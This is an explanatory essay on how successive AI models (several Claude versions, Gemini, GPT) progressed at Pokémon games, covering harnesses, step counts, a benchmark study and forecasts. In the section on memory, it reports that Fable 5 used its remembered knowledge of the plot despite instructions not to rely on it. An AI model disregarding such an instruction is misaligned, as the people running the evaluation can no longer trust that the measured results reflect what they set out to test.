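The critic's success in Mt. Moon suggests a narrower problem than missing executive function. The critic was also Claude, and it recognised the failing plan, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently had some ability to recognise a loop. That ability was unreliable, given how many reviews it took. One commenter had argued that a Claude with a fresh context could recognise a failing plan from a summary of recent steps, while another offered to bet that separate contexts would not work. Claude could also stick to a plan, since it pursued the Route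 4 idea for almost two days. But while playing, it rarely treated a failed plan as evidence that the belief behind it was false.

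## How later models finished the game, and what their progress measures

For most of 2025, new Claude models got no further than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, and Hershey told a Wired reporter that it had won only the same three badges. On the public stream, it had not won a fourth after about 380 hours and 54,000 steps. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025), citing Wired, presents the model's day of unaided play as a sign of better long-term planning, but 3.7 Sonnet had already played for days at a time.

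Hershey gave Opus 4 a single notes file because 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of files, which usually hurt its play. He noticed that Opus 4 kept better track of events. When it recognised that it had spent 100 steps on one problem, he had to reassure it that nothing was wrong. It still did not find a way past the obstacles.

Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the same part of the game faster but also got stuck there. For months, the obstacles were Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get past both.

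| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | Over 200,000 in its longest public run | Mt. Moon, Erika's gym, Team Rocket Hideout |
| Opus 4 | Three badges | 54,000, with the run still going | Erika's gym, Team Rocket Hideout |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, with all eight badges | About 230,000 | Pokémon Mansion (112,000 steps) |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, with all eight badges | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside | Boulder puzzles |
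| Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | Not comparable (325 hours) | Boulder puzzles, switching between tasks |

Opus 4.6 got no further than Opus 4.5, but it reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, whereas Opus 4.5 took some 160,000 in two buildings, Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion. Part of that gap was probably luck, since Opus 4.5 could have saved weeks by picking up one key sooner.

### Why Opus 4.7 succeeded

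Opus 4.7 was released on 16 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and finished the game the next month, most likely because it had better vision. Opus 4.6 had reached the same cave quickly but stalled on puzzles that depend on recognising the floor switches, which Opus 4.7 could see. The viewer who wrote the main accounts of the Opus runs thought Opus 4.7 was smarter than 4.6, though not by much, and that its improved vision happened to be what the last obstacle required.

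Seeing the switches was not enough to solve the puzzles. In one, Opus 4.7 had a note and a stored screenshot showing a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It also still misread things. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use its key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

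This readiness to change tactics helped Opus 4.7 within a puzzle, but it wasted time when the model left one task for another. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, although the harness already marked the walkable squares in the dark. One commenter compared the raw step data with earlier runs and found that Opus 4.7 more often left a dungeon to do other tasks before finishing it. The commenter thought the model could have solved several of these dungeons sooner by staying.

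The new tools seem to have mattered less than expected. Hershey probably added the zoom tool because of the trouble in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 didn't need it there. Zooming did help it read the direction of the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout. The stored screenshots helped in Cerulean City. Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it expected a red roof and this one was blue, but it later worked out from a screenshot that the building with "Poké" on its sign must be the right one.

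Longer button sequences may have helped more. Claude could now press A several times in one step during conversations and menus, so it could run away from wild Pokémon in fewer steps. In Victory Road, where these battles are frequent, this left more of the context window for the puzzles. The change also makes step counts a poor way to compare Opus 4.7 with earlier models. One commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

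Some changes made the game harder. Opus 4.7 had no critic and less general advice in its instructions, so it had to notice for itself when it was stuck. Viewers thought it did this better than Opus 4.5, though perhaps a little less readily than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky that it couldn't use Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier Claude models used Dig when they got confused, which undid their progress and, in Victory Road, would have reset the boulders. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of its six Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One commenter called Dig "kryptonite" for Claude. Another pointed out that Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved each of them several times, so Dig would probably have wasted time without ending the run. The second view seems more likely, given those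 repeated solutions.

Opus 4.7 narrowly lost to the player's rival in the final battles, then bought healing items, came back and won.

### How Gemini and GPT finished earlier

By then, models from Google and OpenAI had been finishing Pokémon games for a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first, finishing Pokémon Blue in May 2025. The run's developer, who does not work for Google, kept adding help as it went on, including instructions as specific as a reminder to use the move Surf when a long route crosses water. Gemini also had a map of where it had been, which drew it towards unexplored areas. When the stream continued after the victory, Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, apparently because its map of the cave was already complete and there were no unexplored areas left to guide it.

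TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3. GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, with a fairly simple harness, though it included a good map.

| Run | Game | Steps | Hours | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 106,505 | 813 | 131 |
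| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 36,801 | 406 | 91 |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | 388 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | 88 |

o3 took half as many steps as Gemini's second run but almost as many hours. A step can contain one button press or a long series of them, and a little reasoning or a lot, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean faster play. Gemini's improvement between its two runs is also hard to attribute, because the second used both a newer version of the model and a more developed harness.

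A Gemini model later completed Pokémon Blue with less help, about two months before Opus 4.7's victory. It did not have the map, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder-puzzle agents, or the information about which squares were walkable, but it could still write its own programs to find paths. The viewer who wrote the main accounts considered this harness comparable to Claude's. If so, Gemini won first even on roughly equal terms.

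### Separating the model from the harness

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026) that these runs can't be compared properly because the games, harnesses and units of counting all differ. For example, they ask whether a full playthrough by Gemini 3 Pro was a better result than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. To make such questions answerable, they describe each system by its tools, its memory, any extra training, the feedback on its actions and the information it receives about the game's state. They can then change either the model or the harness while keeping the other the same.

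The test uses the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game, up to the first gym leader. Agents get screenshots and some facts about their team, but no text about items, moves, puzzles or moving obstacles. There are 15 milestones, and the game keeps running while the model thinks, so thinking time matters. An average human player finished this stretch in 1 hour 22 minutes.

Karten and colleagues first ran five models on their own harness, which has pathfinding, stored knowledge, summarisation and separate agents for tasks such as battles and checking progress. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed every milestone, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 fell in between.

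Without the harness, leading models completed effectively none of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Models did better in general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code, but they often made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of the plan. On this test, the harness largely determined whether a model could finish, and the choice of model then made a large difference to how long it took.

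The times depend on how quickly a model responds as well as how well it decides, so a slow, careful model looks worse here than it would on Claude's stream, where the game waits for each move. The first gym also comes well before any puzzles like those in Victory Road. Karten and colleagues overlook the critic in earlier versions of the harness when they describe Claude Plays Pokémon as having no explicit mechanism for reviewing its own decisions.

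The challenge was also a public competition, in which six of the 22 teams with valid entries passed all the milestones. The winners finished in 40 minutes. They had a language model break the task into parts and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The best entry in which a language model played throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes, close to the human average.

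### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, a few weeks after Opus 4.7's victory, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". FireRed is the 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, with the same region and plot. Anthropic said that Fable 5 received only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game-state text, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay to make sense of the pixel art.

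The run took just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average human player and 325 for Opus 4.7 on Pokémon Red. It was about an hour faster than GPT-5.5's, which used a much more helpful harness. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or attempts, or a full recording. It released two short, edited videos and soon took one down.

In July 2026, a blogger tried to reproduce the result and described the attempt in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The harness was about 800 lines of code and gave Fable 5 one screenshot per step and its own notes, with summarisation every 20 steps. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which did not pause while the model thought. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40. The blogger stopped the run at 2,000 steps, when the model was on the road to Mt. Moon.

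Those 2,000 steps took 6 hours 45 minutes. At about six hours per badge, eight badges would take about 48 hours, which makes Anthropic's result plausible. This is a rough check at best, because most of the places where earlier models got stuck come later in the game.

### How much the model remembered

The blogger then read the model's displayed reasoning and found references to events that had not yet happened in the game. At step 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and that it would later have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel in the next town. The game did not mention the parcel until step 219. The model also wrote the English names of towns and characters throughout, although the screen showed them in Chinese. It evidently recalled the plot despite instructions not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon.

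For comparison, the blogger ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In 763 steps and three attempts from the beginning, Fable 5 never got across one early road, although it correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb back up, and it recorded each failed attempt. The blogger concluded that Fable 5 plays well where it remembers a game in detail, and that its vision does not explain the difference in results.

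The parcel is strong evidence that the model remembered the plot, but the Crystal run is weaker evidence that memory explains the model's success. In FireRed, Fable 5 wrote down broad directions from memory, such as going north through Route 1 to the next city. In Crystal, it also knew which city to head for, but it didn't know how to get past the ledges on one road, which may have been harder to read on the screen. The blogger planned a better test with an altered map, on which remembered directions would be wrong.

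Earlier models also drew on their training data. Gemini's first run got past Cerulean City because the model had learned in training that a tree on the east side blocks the way out. Later Claude models could recall the rough location of cave exits and important items, but their training seemed to include almost nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. This may be why Claude's longest delays came in places like the Pokémon Mansion and Victory Road, where knowing the plot helps little.

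Some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had trained newer models specifically on Pokémon, since good results would attract publicity. There was little reason to suspect this of Opus 4.7, because its improvement was gradual. The FireRed videos raised more suspicion that Fable 5's training data included earlier runs, but they contain too little information to settle the question.

A less familiar game would avoid part of this problem. Anthropic also had Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game whose maps and available cards change every time. Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8, and saving notes improved its results three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. So at least some of the progress carries over to a game with no fixed route to memorise.

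### Persistence and the "fail upwards" objection

Most observers saw no single breakthrough. *On getting unstuck*, an essay prompted by Opus 4.7's victory, describes Claude as improving steadily at several things at once, including memory and spatial reasoning, until it was just good enough to pass the last obstacles. The record of the runs supports this, since Opus 4.6 had already made most of the gain in speed but one kind of puzzle kept it from finishing.

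Another viewer, writing while Opus 4.5 was in Victory Road, gave more weight to persistence. Viewers had repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked Hershey to intervene, only for Claude to stumble on the solution. This viewer thought a human with the same weaknesses would have given up long before.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that Pokémon is a poor test of planning because its progress is permanent. The player cannot lose a badge after beating a gym leader, so a model that has some chance of blundering through each obstacle will eventually "fail upwards" to the end. The game also divides the task into parts and largely fixes their order. On this view, Pokémon tests whether a model can solve a series of separate problems, but not whether it can break down a large goal for itself.

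Finishing was less inevitable than the objection implies, though the objection is right about badges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played for more than 200,000 steps without a fourth badge, and Hershey reset an earlier run because the model's false notes left it with no realistic way forward. Players can also lose progress inside a cave or throw away something they need. Persistence led to a finished game only once a model had a reasonable chance at every obstacle. So a finished game is still better evidence of competence at each part than of a good overall plan.

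### The forecasts

In March 2025, when Claude was stuck in Mt. Moon, one commenter predicted that an AI would finish Pokémon Red within three months and that everyone who had found the stream discouraging would have to reconsider. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the near-identical Pokémon Blue in May, so the forecast was roughly right about AI models in general, although Claude took 14 months.

At about the same time, another commenter had predicted that one of the labs would eventually succeed, but with a harness designed to keep the model on course and a model trained on all the advice on beating Pokémon. The prediction fits Gemini's first victory quite well, except that an independent developer built the harness. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since Hershey kept his harness fairly simple and removed some of the help.

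Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus in 2025 expected Claude to win much earlier than it did. From February 2026, they mostly expected it to finish in May or June, and they were right. The question was easier by then, because Opus 4.5 had already won all eight badges and only Victory Road and the final battles remained.
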